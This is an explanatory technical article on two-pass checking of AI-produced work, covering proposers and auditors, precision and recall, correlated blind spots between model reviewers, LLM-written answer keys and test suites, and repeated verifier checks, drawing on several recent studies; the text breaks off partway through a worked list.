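# Separate passes for completeness and minimality when AI systems check their own work

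## Missing items, unjustified items and the two passes that look for them

Many AI systems now check program code, mathematical proofs, contracts and sets of tests before a person relies on them. The result of such a check may omit something that belongs in it or include something that does not. Some pipelines therefore use two passes. The first lists everything that might belong, and the second deletes from that list whatever it cannot justify.

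Suppose a code change adds discount codes to an online shop's checkout and contains three real defects. A customer who clicks twice gets the discount twice, a large discount pushes the total below zero, and the checkout accepts expired codes. A language model reads the change with instructions to report anything suspicious. This pass is the *proposer*, which lists candidates and is meant to miss as little as possible. It returns five reports: the double click, the negative total, a "wrong refund" that is really the negative total again as it appears in the payments module, a database attack, and a crash on an empty basket.

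A second session then checks the five reports one by one against the code. This pass is the *auditor*, which removes any proposed item it cannot justify. For the double-click report, it writes and runs a small test and sees two discounts. The test is an *external check* because its result does not depend on a model's opinion. The database attack fails because the library already neutralises hostile input, and an earlier line of code rejects empty baskets, so the auditor deletes both of those reports and keeps the other three.

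The two deleted reports were *over-inclusions*, items on the list that do not belong there. The expired codes are an *omission*, an item that belongs on the list but is missing. No report mentioned the expiry date, so nothing led the auditor to check it. *Completeness* means that nothing that belongs is missing, so the final list is incomplete.

The list is *minimal* in a weaker sense but not in a stronger one. The weaker sense requires every item to have its own justification, and the three surviving reports meet this requirement because each describes something that really goes wrong. The stronger sense requires that no item can be removed without losing something. The list fails this requirement because two reports describe the negative total and only one of them is needed.

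The stronger requirement calls for a different kind of auditor. An auditor that sees only one report at a time can't detect duplicates. One that compares every report with the full list, but judges them all at once, will find each of two duplicates unnecessary because of the other and delete both, so a real bug is no longer reported. The auditor has to delete duplicates one at a time and recheck the remaining reports after each deletion.

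Two fractions measure how far a list falls short:

Recall = distinct real defects on the list ÷ all real defects in the change

Precision = reports on the list that describe a real defect ÷ all reports on the list

The proposer's list had a recall of 2/3 and a precision of 3/5. The audit raised precision to 3/3 and left recall alone.

Precision is easier to measure than recall, because a person can check each item on the list, while recall also requires a count of what the list leaves out. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) had to estimate that count in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, because nobody knows how many defects a piece of working code contains. The usual solution is to plant known errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific preprints and counted how many each of twelve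 AI reviewers reported. On the astrophysics papers, the best system found 70.6% and the best single model 61.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro with a one-sentence prompt found 11.9%. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so these figures are better for ranking reviewers than for predicting recall in daily use.

### The arithmetic of proposing and deleting

Now suppose a much larger change has 100 real defects. The proposer names 60 of them and adds 140 false reports. The final list depends on the auditor.

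| Auditor | Real defects left | False reports left | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 140 | 30% | 60% |
| Keeps 90% of true items, passes 15% of false ones | 54 | 21 | 72% | 54% |
| Keeps 90% of true items, passes 50% of false ones | 54 | 70 | 44% | 54% |
| Keeps 50% of true items, passes 5% of false ones | 30 | 7 | 81% | 30% |
| Perfect | 60 | 0 | 100% | 60% |

If the auditor keeps a share k of the true items and lets through a share f of the false ones, final recall is the proposer's recall multiplied by k. Precision is easiest to follow as odds. The proposer's list has 60 true items to 140 false ones, and the audit multiplies those odds by k/f. That ratio is 6 for the auditor in the second row and 1.8 for the lenient one below it. An auditor with k equal to f is deleting at random, so it throws away real defects and leaves precision about the same.

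Since k cannot exceed 1, an auditor that only removes items cannot raise recall above the proposer's 60%. It cannot add the 40 defects the proposer missed, however good its judgment is.

The auditor in the fourth row has 81% precision, the highest of any imperfect auditor in the table, but it got there by discarding half of the real findings. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, describes this problem in AI code review. When most deleted items are wrong, precision rises, but the report does not show how many of the deleted items were real. In one run of Kwon's own pipeline, requiring models from different families to agree before a finding counted lowered the error rate, and the number of accepted findings fell from eight to six. Kwon presents this run only as an anecdote, but sensibly concludes from the general problem that nobody should mark a review as complete until someone has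 examined what it deleted.

Some designs let the auditor send work back, so items the proposer missed can still be added. *LearnActCoder* (2026) describes a system that assigns medical codes to hospital discharge notes. Its proposer works from a prompt that favours recall, then rechecks the note, category by category, for codes it missed. Its auditor mainly removes weakly supported codes, but it can also request a revised complete set, for at most three rounds. To the extent that an auditor can add items or prompt additions, it is doing a proposer's work, and the items it misses also affect completeness.

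Software teams used this arrangement with human reviewers long before language models. In the inspections that Porter and colleagues followed at Lucent, a telecommunications company, developers first read the code alone and wrote down suspected defects, then met to decide which were real. Only 13% of the suspected defects were real, and the meetings rejected about 26%. Of the issues that the meetings recorded, 18% were true defects, which makes the meetings a weak filter if only true defects count. But another 60% concerned readability or coding style, and the code's authors made changes in response, so whether the meetings filtered well depends on whether such issues belong on the list.

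The Lucent meetings also added items. About 30% of all defects were first found there, compared with about 5% or 25% in earlier studies. By contrast, *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) reports a controlled experiment with 24 three-person groups in which reviews with a meeting did not find significantly more defects than reviews without one, but were significantly better at reducing false positives. In both cases, the human second pass was useful at least partly because it removed unjustified items. Whether it also helped find missing ones seems to have varied from place to place.

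### When two reviewers miss the same item

When a second reviewer searches from scratch, an omission remains only if both reviewers miss it. If their misses were independent, the chance of that would be the product of their miss rates, so two reviewers who each miss 30% of the defects would together miss 9%.

Misses tend to cluster, however. A *blind spot* is a kind of error that a given model, or family of models, reliably fails to notice, and two reviewers with the same blind spot fail together. *Correlated errors* are errors that two checkers make on the same items more often than chance would produce. Let m1 and m2 be the two miss rates and ρ the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they coincide exactly. Then

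P(both miss) = m1·m2 + ρ·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance alone. The second is the covariance of the two misses, which is their correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of each. An event with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1−m)). If both miss rates are 30%, the square root in the second term is 0.21, so a correlation of 0.5 adds 10.5 percentage points to the 9% expected by chance, and the joint miss rate is 19.5%. At ρ = 1 the joint miss rate is 30%, because the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

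Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for the closely related case of two models that accept the same false claim. They also point out that the joint rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two individual rates. Two checkers with error rates of 10% and 5% err together on 0.5% of the claims if they are independent, and on 5% if they are as strongly correlated as possible.

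Measured correlations between models' errors are well above zero. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 among models that judged the same claims in writing. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families labeled the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. If two reviewers each miss 30% of problems and their misses correlate to a similar degree, about 14% to 17% of problems get past both, instead of the 9% expected if their misses were independent.

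Choosing a more accurate reviewer can reduce joint misses about as much as choosing a less similar one, and accuracy is often easier to improve. For the pair that jointly misses 19.5%, replacing one reviewer with a better one that misses 20%, at the same correlation, lowers the joint rate to 15.2%. Keeping the weaker reviewer and cutting the correlation from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers it to 15.3%.

Gorbett and colleagues saw this trade-off in data from 15 open-weight models. They trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered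 far more than whether the two models came from different families.

### Two uses of independence

Two proposers omit fewer items between them when they are independent. If each searches the whole change and someone merges their lists, the merged list lacks only the items both missed, and the joint-miss formula gives that share directly. But the merged list is longer, because it includes both proposers' false reports.

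Independence between a proposer and an auditor instead reduces the number of false items that survive. Suppose that, of all the wrong claims a reviewer might plausibly make about a change, the proposer makes 20% and the auditor would accept 15% if shown them. If the two judgments are unrelated, the auditor passes 15% of the proposer's false reports, as in the second row of the table above. If they correlate at 0.5, the same formula shows that both accept about 10% of all the wrong claims, which is half of the ones the proposer made. The auditor's overall acceptance rate for wrong claims is still 15%, but it accepts more of this proposer's mistakes, and that alone lowers the precision of the final list from 72% to roughly 44%.

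This second kind of independence does not help catch the bug with expired discount codes. An auditor that only deletes items might have recognised the bug, but it was never asked to look for missing ones. If a team is worried about omissions, a more independent auditor will not help unless it also searches the code itself.

### What the two passes can share

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, list the technical components that can make an AI auditor fail along with the system it audits: the model family and version, the training data that shaped its behaviour, the tools, the safety filters and the hosting environment. They treat evidence separately. Weights, conversation, evidence and specification deserve attention in proposer and auditor passes.

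Two sessions of one model share the same *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models answered questions about medical images and then judged wrong answers, both their own and the other models'. All six accepted their own errors more readily, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times higher after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how persuasive each model's errors were. These were fairly small open-weight models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the strongest current ones.

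Using models from different vendors does not guarantee different errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the two have no publicly known connection. More accurate models also had more correlated errors. Still, mixing models helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had programs written by language models vote on the correct output. With programs from different models, voting achieved 43% to 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30% when one model had written all the programs.

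A shared conversation exposes the auditor to the reasoning that led to the work. A *fresh context*, meaning a new session in which the auditor does not see that conversation, removes this source of agreement but not the shared weights. The judges in Jin and colleagues' study already worked in fresh contexts and did not know who had written an answer. The researchers also had models solve questions again without seeing the earlier wrong answer. In 79% of cases, the new answer matched the old error or was compatible with it.

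Reviewers who have nothing else in common can still fail together if they rely on the same evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) reports simulations in which two out of three reviewers had to agree. When all three relied on the same faulty observation, the group's failure rate rose from 0.4% to 99.6%. New evidence can also help more than a new reviewer. In Zubeldia and colleagues' peer-review benchmark, the system that always fetched and read the cited papers caught 46.7% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. That advantage disappeared on machine-learning papers, apparently because the models had already learned the literature.

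Finally, both passes usually work from one *specification*, the statement of what the work should do. If the requirements for the checkout never mention expiry dates, the proposer may have no reason to report the missing test, and if it does report it, the auditor may delete the report as unjustified. Even a sound specification can lead separate workers into the same errors. The classic evidence is a 1986 experiment on human programmers.

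### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers had proposed making critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and choosing the output by vote. The expected benefit depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million further cases and compared each program's 241 output values with those of a trusted reference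 program.

Six of the programs never failed, and every one succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the observed rates would have produced about 126. On two of the 1,255 cases, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults the researchers found occurred in two or more programs, and programs from different universities shared faults. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but wrong in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision.

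Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. One explanation they considered is that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. If so, some correlation between reviewers will always remain. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that reviewers with no component in common still miss the same hard cases, so removing shared components can only eliminate the rest of the correlation.

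Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI coding agents instead of students. They admitted 48 programs, written in three languages by agents from five systems. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents made the same geometric mistake. For three points, they computed the circle that passes through all of them instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The old specification was still ambiguous about angles in two other conditions.

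Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases. Most of that gain came from outvoting rare bad programs, especially one that failed 10,469 times. At the 95th percentile, the count fell only from 429 failures for single programs to 419 for groups of three, because programs in those groups failed on the same cases.

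## Answer keys and test suites written by language models

Knight and Leveson could count shared failures because they had a trusted reference program to compare each output with. Many AI pipelines have no such reference, so a language model writes one, such as an answer key for a school test, a test suite for a program, or a list of outputs to reward when training another model. Correct work fails if the answer key omits a valid answer, and wrong work passes if the key includes an invalid one.

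*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), by Wenhui Chen, Jianlin Chen and colleagues, compares how well language models write answer keys and test suites with how well they judge single answers. This matters for two-pass checking because a proposer has to produce a whole set, while an auditor can judge one candidate at a time. The models were better at judging, but when they reviewed finished answer keys, they caught wrong entries far more often than missing ones.

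### Judging one candidate and writing the whole set

The researchers gave models the same material in two forms. In the judging form, a model sees one candidate and answers whether it belongs. In the writing form, it produces the complete set in a single reply. Both forms receive an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A key that lists half of the valid answers and nothing else has an F1 of 0.67.

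There are four kinds of task:

- Word lists: the model sees 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and has to find the words that fit.
- Number lists: the same exercise with whole numbers and rules such as "is prime".
- Program tests: the model reads the description of a programming task. It either judges whether one program is correct or writes a suite of tests, which the researchers run on a pool of 1,560 correct and 904 wrong programs.
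- Synonyms: the model sees a definition with an example sentence and has to find every word that has this meaning. The reference list comes from WordNet, a large dictionary database.

Simple code applies the rules to the words and numbers, an extensive existing test suite sorts the programs, and WordNet determines which words count as synonyms, so no language model does any of the grading. A model that graded answer keys would need to identify the complete set itself, which is the ability under test, and it might miss the same answers as the model that wrote the key. The rules are trivial, the existing tests may miss bugs, and WordNet lacks some real synonyms, but a gap that appears in all four tasks is unlikely to come from any one of these weaknesses.

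These are the F1 scores of Qwen2.5-72B, the largest of the four open-weight models that the researchers used to study the effect of size:

| Task | Judging | Writing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Number lists | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Program tests | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Synonyms | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.60 |

The synonym gap is probably overstated, because the scoring counts a genuine synonym as an error when WordNet lacks it, and the judging form rarely includes such words. The word lists don't have this problem. On those lists, writing improved from 0.26 for the 3-billion-weight model to 0.48 for the 72-billion-weight model, but judging also improved, and the gap settled at about 0.29. The gap varied between model families and was only 0.04 for Mistral-7B.

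The researchers then asked for the rule instead of the list. Each model wrote a short Python function that accepts or rejects a word, and a computer ran the function on all 15 words. F1 rose to between 0.98 and 1.00 for all three models, including the smallest model, which had scored 0.26 when it wrote out the words. The prompt contained the rule, so the models only had to restate it in code, but the result shows that they understood which words belonged and failed at producing the list.

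Some of that failure comes from clerical errors. The smallest model wrote many words that were not on the list it had just read, and these made up 42% of its output. In another control, models marked every word true or false in one reply, so they no longer had to copy a selection or decide when to stop. This raised the 14-billion-parameter model's F1 from 0.40 to 0.53, still well below the 0.76 it reached when it judged words one at a time.

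### What goes wrong in a test suite

Test suites fail differently from word lists. The 72-billion-parameter model's suites rejected 97% of the wrong programs, but they also rejected 58% of the correct ones. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) recommends reporting both rates, since a suite can catch many faults simply by being too strict.

Of the 164 suites by the 14-billion-parameter model that the researchers examined, 115 ran properly but rejected the known-correct solution because an expected result was wrong, 15 crashed, and 34 accepted the solution. One task asks for a program that separates groups of parentheses. Its description does not mention malformed input, but the model's suite required a particular error message for it and so rejected the correct solution. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports a similar problem on other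 material: about half of the generated tests failed, perhaps mainly because of wrong expected results.

In the terms used for the checkout example, the invented demand is an over-inclusion in the suite that causes an omission from the set of programs the suite accepts. An auditor that deletes unjustified tests can therefore make the suite accept correct programs it had rejected, whereas deleting entries from an answer key can never restore a missing answer.

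### Why a reviewer cannot certify that nothing is missing

Suppose a model writes a key for the sense "something that people copy from", and the key contains archetype, original and copy. WordNet gives archetype, original and pilot for roughly this sense. A reviewer then checks the model's key with a perfect judge, one that is always right about any word the reviewer puts to it.

1. The reviewer asks about the three words in the key. The judge accepts archetype and original and rejects copy, so the reviewer deletes it.
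2. To find a missing word, the reviewer has to think of one. It asks about template and specimen, and the judge rejects both.
3. The complete set could be archetype and original, or it could be archetype, original and pilot. The judge would have given the same five answers in either case.
4. The reviewer therefore can't tell whether the key is complete. Only a question about pilot would settle it, and the reviewer has to think of pilot before it can ask.

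The same argument applies to any set, as long as at least one possible member is never asked about. It also applies to human reviewers and to mathematics problems that require every solution.

The argument is only about certainty, and the reviewer may still find omissions. It might happen to think of "pilot". If it knew that the set had three members, it could tell from the remaining two that one was missing, though not which. And if the possible members form a short list, as in the 15-word tasks, the reviewer can check every one and prove the key complete.

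The models being tested can also expose gaps in an answer key, in effect serving as extra proposers. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about early reading, found that some of its keys lacked valid answers when many models kept giving the same unlisted synonym.

### Reviewers and planted errors

To measure how often omissions are found, the researchers planted errors in synonym keys. They used 240 keys in each of three conditions: unchanged, with two wrong words added, and with two valid words removed. A model then reviewed each key and named words to remove and words to add. A planted error counted as found only if the model named that exact word.

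| Reviewer | Wrong words found | Missing words found | Removals per unchanged key | Additions per unchanged key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The two smaller models found wrong words six to seven times as often as missing ones. They added about one word to every key that needed none, but they seldom added the right words to keys that were missing some. The largest model recovered more missing words but also added more than five words to each complete key. Some of these additions may be real synonyms that WordNet lacks, so the number of bad additions is probably lower.

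The removals are equally suspect. A complete key had three to eight words, and the smallest reviewer deleted about two of them. A reviewer that deletes so many words will remove many planted errors by chance.

The researchers therefore repeated the test with GPT-5.1 as the reviewer and subtracted false alarms. They used 114 word-list keys, where the reviewer could see every candidate, and 240 synonym keys. The false-alarm column gives the share of unchanged keys on which GPT-5.1 made the same type of edit. The last column gives the difference in percentage points with its 95% interval.

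| Task and planted error | Found | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists, wrong words | 94.3% | 64.0% | +30.3 (21.5 to 39.5) |
| Word lists, missing words | 63.6% | 54.4% | +9.2 (−1.3 to 19.7) |
| Synonyms, wrong words | 85.8% | 65.4% | +20.4 (13.3 to 27.3) |
| Synonyms, missing words | 56.9% | 84.2% | −27.3 (−33.7 to −20.8) |

GPT-5.1 found wrong words clearly more often than it raised false alarms. For missing words, the two rates were indistinguishable on the word lists, and on the synonyms it raised false alarms more often than it found missing words.

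This subtraction understates the reviewer's ability, though, because a planted omission counts as found only if the reviewer names the deleted word, while any addition to a complete key counts as a false alarm. A reviewer that added random English words would almost never name the right synonym, so finding 57% of the deleted words takes real skill. But the reviewer also made additions to 84% of the complete keys, so an addition is weak evidence that a key was incomplete, and someone would have to check each one.

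The same asymmetry appears in medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models that check AI-written clinical notes against the transcript of the consultation. The test used 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a clean note and a copy with one fact removed, added or altered. Eight judge designs scored the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one had been removed, where guessing gives 50%. *AbsenceBench* (2025) had already shown that models miss simple deletions even when given both the original and the edited text.

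Rewording the judge's instructions or taking several votes barely helped. It worked better to have a model first list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and then check the note for each fact. On a held-out set of pairs, this raised the score for omissions to 79%, while the best ordinary judge ranged from 53% to 65%. Giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score produced only about a third of the improvement, and the rest came from a separate verdict on each fact.

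The gain in practice is still modest. The procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. A single prompt that told the model to list and check the facts in one reply flagged 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Both methods mostly failed when another part of the note restated the missing fact. But they show how a second pass can find what the first one left out by going back to the source and making its own list.

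### Ten samples and a filter

Since models judge better than they write, an obvious remedy is to let a model propose freely and then judge its own proposals. Wenhui Chen and colleagues tested this by asking a model for the complete set ten times, with enough randomness to vary the answers, and merging the ten lists. The same model then judged each word on the merged list separately and kept those it accepted. The researchers had predicted that this would clearly beat a single pass if the only difficulty was writing out the set.

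| Model | One pass: precision, recall, F1 | Merged list: precision, recall | After the filter: precision, recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.13, 0.28, 0.169 | 0.072, 0.425 | 0.121, 0.188, 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19, 0.34, 0.229 | 0.100, 0.548 | 0.161, 0.491, 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14, 0.40, 0.192 | 0.057, 0.521 | 0.167, 0.393, 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12, 0.42, 0.168 | 0.045, 0.490 | 0.094, 0.442, 0.143 |

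Two passes scored lower than one for three of the four models and about the same for the 14-billion-parameter model. Merging the proposer's ten lists raised recall in every case, as intended, but also added a great many wrong words.

Both passes have to be good because each one limits F1. The filter only removes words, so final recall cannot exceed the recall R of the merged list. If the filter achieves precision P, F1 cannot exceed 2RP ÷ (R + P). For the 14-billion-parameter model, R is 0.52 and P is 0.167, so the limit is about 0.25. A perfect filter would raise it to 0.69, but a perfect proposer with the same final precision would raise it only to 0.29. The wrong words that survived the filter therefore limited F1 more than the correct words missing from the merged list.

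The researchers describe the filter as barely better than chance, which seems too harsh for the 14-billion-parameter model. Its merged list had about 17 wrong words for every right one, and the filter cut this to about five. The table's averages suggest that it kept roughly three quarters of the right words and roughly a quarter of the wrong ones. A filter that accurate would be a useful auditor for a proposer that is right 30% of the time, as in the earlier example with 100 defects. Here it mostly offset the errors added by sampling ten times.

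A model's own proposals may also be unusually hard for it to judge. The researchers took the wrong words in the judging task from nearby entries in WordNet, while the wrong words on the merged list came from the model itself, which had already treated each one as plausible once. This may also be why Jin and colleagues' models accepted their own errors more readily.

There is also some doubt about which task these figures describe. The researchers label them as word-list results, but they look like synonym results:

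- One-pass F1 was between 0.17 and 0.23. The same four models scored 0.15 to 0.25 on synonyms and 0.26 to 0.48 on word lists.
- On the word lists, about 5 of the 15 words are correct on average, so copying out the whole list would already give a precision of about a third. The merged lists had a precision of 0.10 or less.
- An appendix reports repeated sampling on the word lists. With eight samples, the three larger models reached a recall of 0.65 to 0.80, whereas here they reached only 0.49 to 0.55 with ten.

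If the figures come from the synonym task, the failure is less conclusive. Ten samples would produce more genuine synonyms that WordNet lacks, and each would lower the measured precision. The test would then show that the two-pass design failed by WordNet's standard, but not how it performs against a complete reference.

The word-list results are more encouraging on that question. When the three larger models judged each of the 15 words separately and a program collected the accepted ones, F1 was between 0.65 and 0.73, compared with 0.41 to 0.48 when they wrote the list in one go. No proposer was needed, because the 15 words already included everything that could belong. Splitting the work helps most when a complete list of candidates is easy to get, which is not the case for finding synonyms.

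### Omissions in a school-test pipeline

The researchers first encountered the problem in a system that writes English test questions for American schools, described in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026). A model drafts a question and its answer key, then takes the role of a hostile reviewer in the same conversation. It must delete every answer that does not fit the blank. It must also think of three to five answers an expert might write and add any that fit. The review thus combines an auditor's task with a proposer's.

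A commercial language-model evaluator scored 43,227 questions written by ten models. Fill-in-the-blank questions, which need a complete list of acceptable answers, passed less often than multiple-choice questions. Of the 2,586 that failed, 316 did so because of a missing answer and 33 because of a wrong one, according to the evaluator's comments. The reviewer had been asked to look for missing answers, but this was evidently not enough.

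That ratio of about ten to one is only as reliable as the evaluator. When it scored the same fill-in questions again, it confirmed only 25% of its failing verdicts, compared with about 96% of its passing ones. Chen and colleagues also had models from three other vendors judge a sample, and these agreed only weakly with the evaluator on what to accept. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.13 after adjusting for how rarely questions fail. Still, when GPT-5.1 rejected fill-in questions that the evaluator had passed, it cited an incomplete key in 12 of 13 cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 18 of 31. Omissions seem to be the more common error, but no human has checked the ratio.

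Other field evidence is weaker. As the developers added rules to the prompt, over-inclusions in one set of failing questions fell from 8 to 3 and omissions rose from 2 to 4. This fits the idea that stricter instructions reduce one kind of error and increase the other. But each round had only 10 to 12 failing questions, and the prompt changed between rounds, so the shift is little evidence of the effect of the review itself.

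An incomplete key can also reduce a model's accuracy if the model trains on it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* trained a small model twice on number problems, once with the exact set of answers as the reward and once with a key written by a language model. The written key contained 93% of the valid answers, and training on it gave accuracy 1.9 percentage points lower than training on the exact set. On synonyms, where the written key contained only 51% of WordNet's answers, accuracy was 18.5 points lower than with WordNet as the reward. The second figure is inflated because WordNet was also used to score the results.

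### When models reason before they answer

In most of these experiments, models had to give one answer immediately, without reasoning first. The researchers chose this setting because many pipelines produce keys and tests that way, but it limits how far the results generalize, and the effect of reasoning differs between tasks.

On word lists, reasoning nearly removed the gap between writing and judging. With a low reasoning setting, GPT-5.1's F1 for writing rose from 0.67 to 0.98, and its gap shrank to 0.008, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.8's F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.96, with a remaining gap of 0.035. A model that reasons can apply the rule to each word in the list before it answers, which amounts to a judging pass inside a single reply.

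Reasoning improved test suites less reliably. On 80 programming tasks, the F1 of Opus's suites rose from 0.65 to 0.86, and the gap between its suites and its judging fell from 0.27 to 0.10. GPT-5.1's F1 fell from 0.56 to 0.48, which could be noise. A model writing a test has to work out the right result from a description, and more reasoning may also lead it to invent more requirements. The researchers did not try reasoning on synonyms, and they ran the ten-sample test only on the older Qwen2.5 models, so a current reasoning model might do better at both.

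Other evidence suggests that reasoning does not eliminate omissions. The models that wrote the school-test questions all used reasoning. In the clinical notes, a high reasoning setting raised an ordinary judge's score for omissions from 57% to 67%, well below the 79% achieved by checking facts one by one. The judge also got better at detecting added and altered facts, so reasoning did not eliminate the difference between the two kinds of error.

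### Checking a test suite against a known-correct program

A program known to be correct provides an external check on a test suite, because a suite that rejects it must be wrong. Wenhui Chen and colleagues discarded every suite that failed this check and ran the remaining suites on other correct programs.

| Model that wrote the suites | Correct programs rejected, all suites | Suites that pass the check | Correct programs rejected, passing suites |
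|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 35% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 20% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71% | 27% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58% | 39% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79% | 21% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 13% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 5% | 0.0% |

The check removed nearly all of the false rejections, but it also discarded most of the suites. A suite could also pass by testing almost nothing. This was rare among the Qwen suites, and those that passed still caught 83% to 92% of wrong programs. Few of the Mistral suites passed. Those that did caught only 54% of wrong programs, and a quarter of them accepted every program.

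Much of what the check throws away is repairable. A typical bad test has a sensible input and a wrong expected result, and running the known-correct program on that input supplies the right result. The researchers corrected every wrong value this way without deleting any tests. For one set of suites by the 14-billion model, the share that passed rose from 21% to 69%. The repaired suites rejected 3.6% of correct programs that had played no part in the repair, and they caught 94.6% of wrong ones. The gain was larger for models that wrote worse suites: the number of usable suites rose 4.7-fold for Llama-3.2-3B, 6.9-fold for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.6-fold for Mistral-7B. The models had chosen good inputs, and execution supplied the part they had got wrong. (Execution can also test a reviewer's objections to code.)

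The correct programs in this experiment came from Qwen models, so they may have fit the Qwen-written tests better than other correct programs would. The 14-billion-parameter model's repaired suites rejected 7.5% of correct programs from three other model families, and Mistral's rejected 16.1%. These rates are still far below those before any check, but they suggest that some tests require features of one particular solution.

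Correcting the expected results does not fix every bad test. The suites that still failed after repair all contained tests that required an error the task never called for, and these have no correct value to substitute. Other tests have invalid inputs. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes tests whose expected results came from a reference solution but whose inputs broke the conditions of the problem. These inputs passed the input checks and caused correct answers to fail.

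Both remedies also require a known-correct program, which is often what the team is trying to write. A few examples checked by hand can stand in for it, but they catch fewer bad suites. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) instead generates programs and tests independently and discards tests that are inconsistent with the programs. This needs no known-correct program, but it relies on the programs and tests having different mistakes. If a program and a test reflect the same misreading of the description, they are consistent with each other, and the wrong test stays in the suite.

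## What repeated checks achieve when the checkers share blind spots

A team without a known-correct program can still check each item several times and keep only the items that pass every check. If each check lets through 30% of the wrong items that reach it, about one wrong item in 400 remains after five checks. This holds only if the fifth check catches errors as easily as the first. When the checkers share blind spots, later checks catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, and extra checks can even lower the precision of the final list.

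### Checks that fail independently

According to *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), one check multiplies the odds that an item is correct by a fixed ratio, as the single auditor did in the example with 100 defects. If the checks err independently, each further check multiplies the odds again. On a logarithmic scale these multiplications become additions, so every check of the same quality adds the same amount of evidence.

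In Aksu's example, 55% of a model's answers are correct, and each check accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Passing a check therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 4. After five checks, the odds rise from 1.22 to 1,252, so 99.9% of the accepted answers are correct. But only a third of the correct answers pass all five checks, since 0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33. Losing correct answers matters little in the systems Aksu describes, which generate new answers until one passes. An auditor who applied the same checks to a fixed list of bug reports would lose two thirds of the real defects.

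Aksu also proves that checks that all use the same evidence cannot produce a better decision than the best one that evidence allows. Aksu leaves an exact theory of checks that are only partly correlated as an open problem.

### When some errors pass more easily than others

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, takes up that open problem by changing one assumption, so that each wrong item has its own probability α of passing a check. An obvious slip might have an α of 0.05, while a plausible argument with a hidden gap might have an α of 0.95. For any given item, the checks are still independent of each other. Below, k is the number of checks.

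1. A share p0 of the items is correct. For now, suppose that the checks never reject a correct item, so all of these pass.
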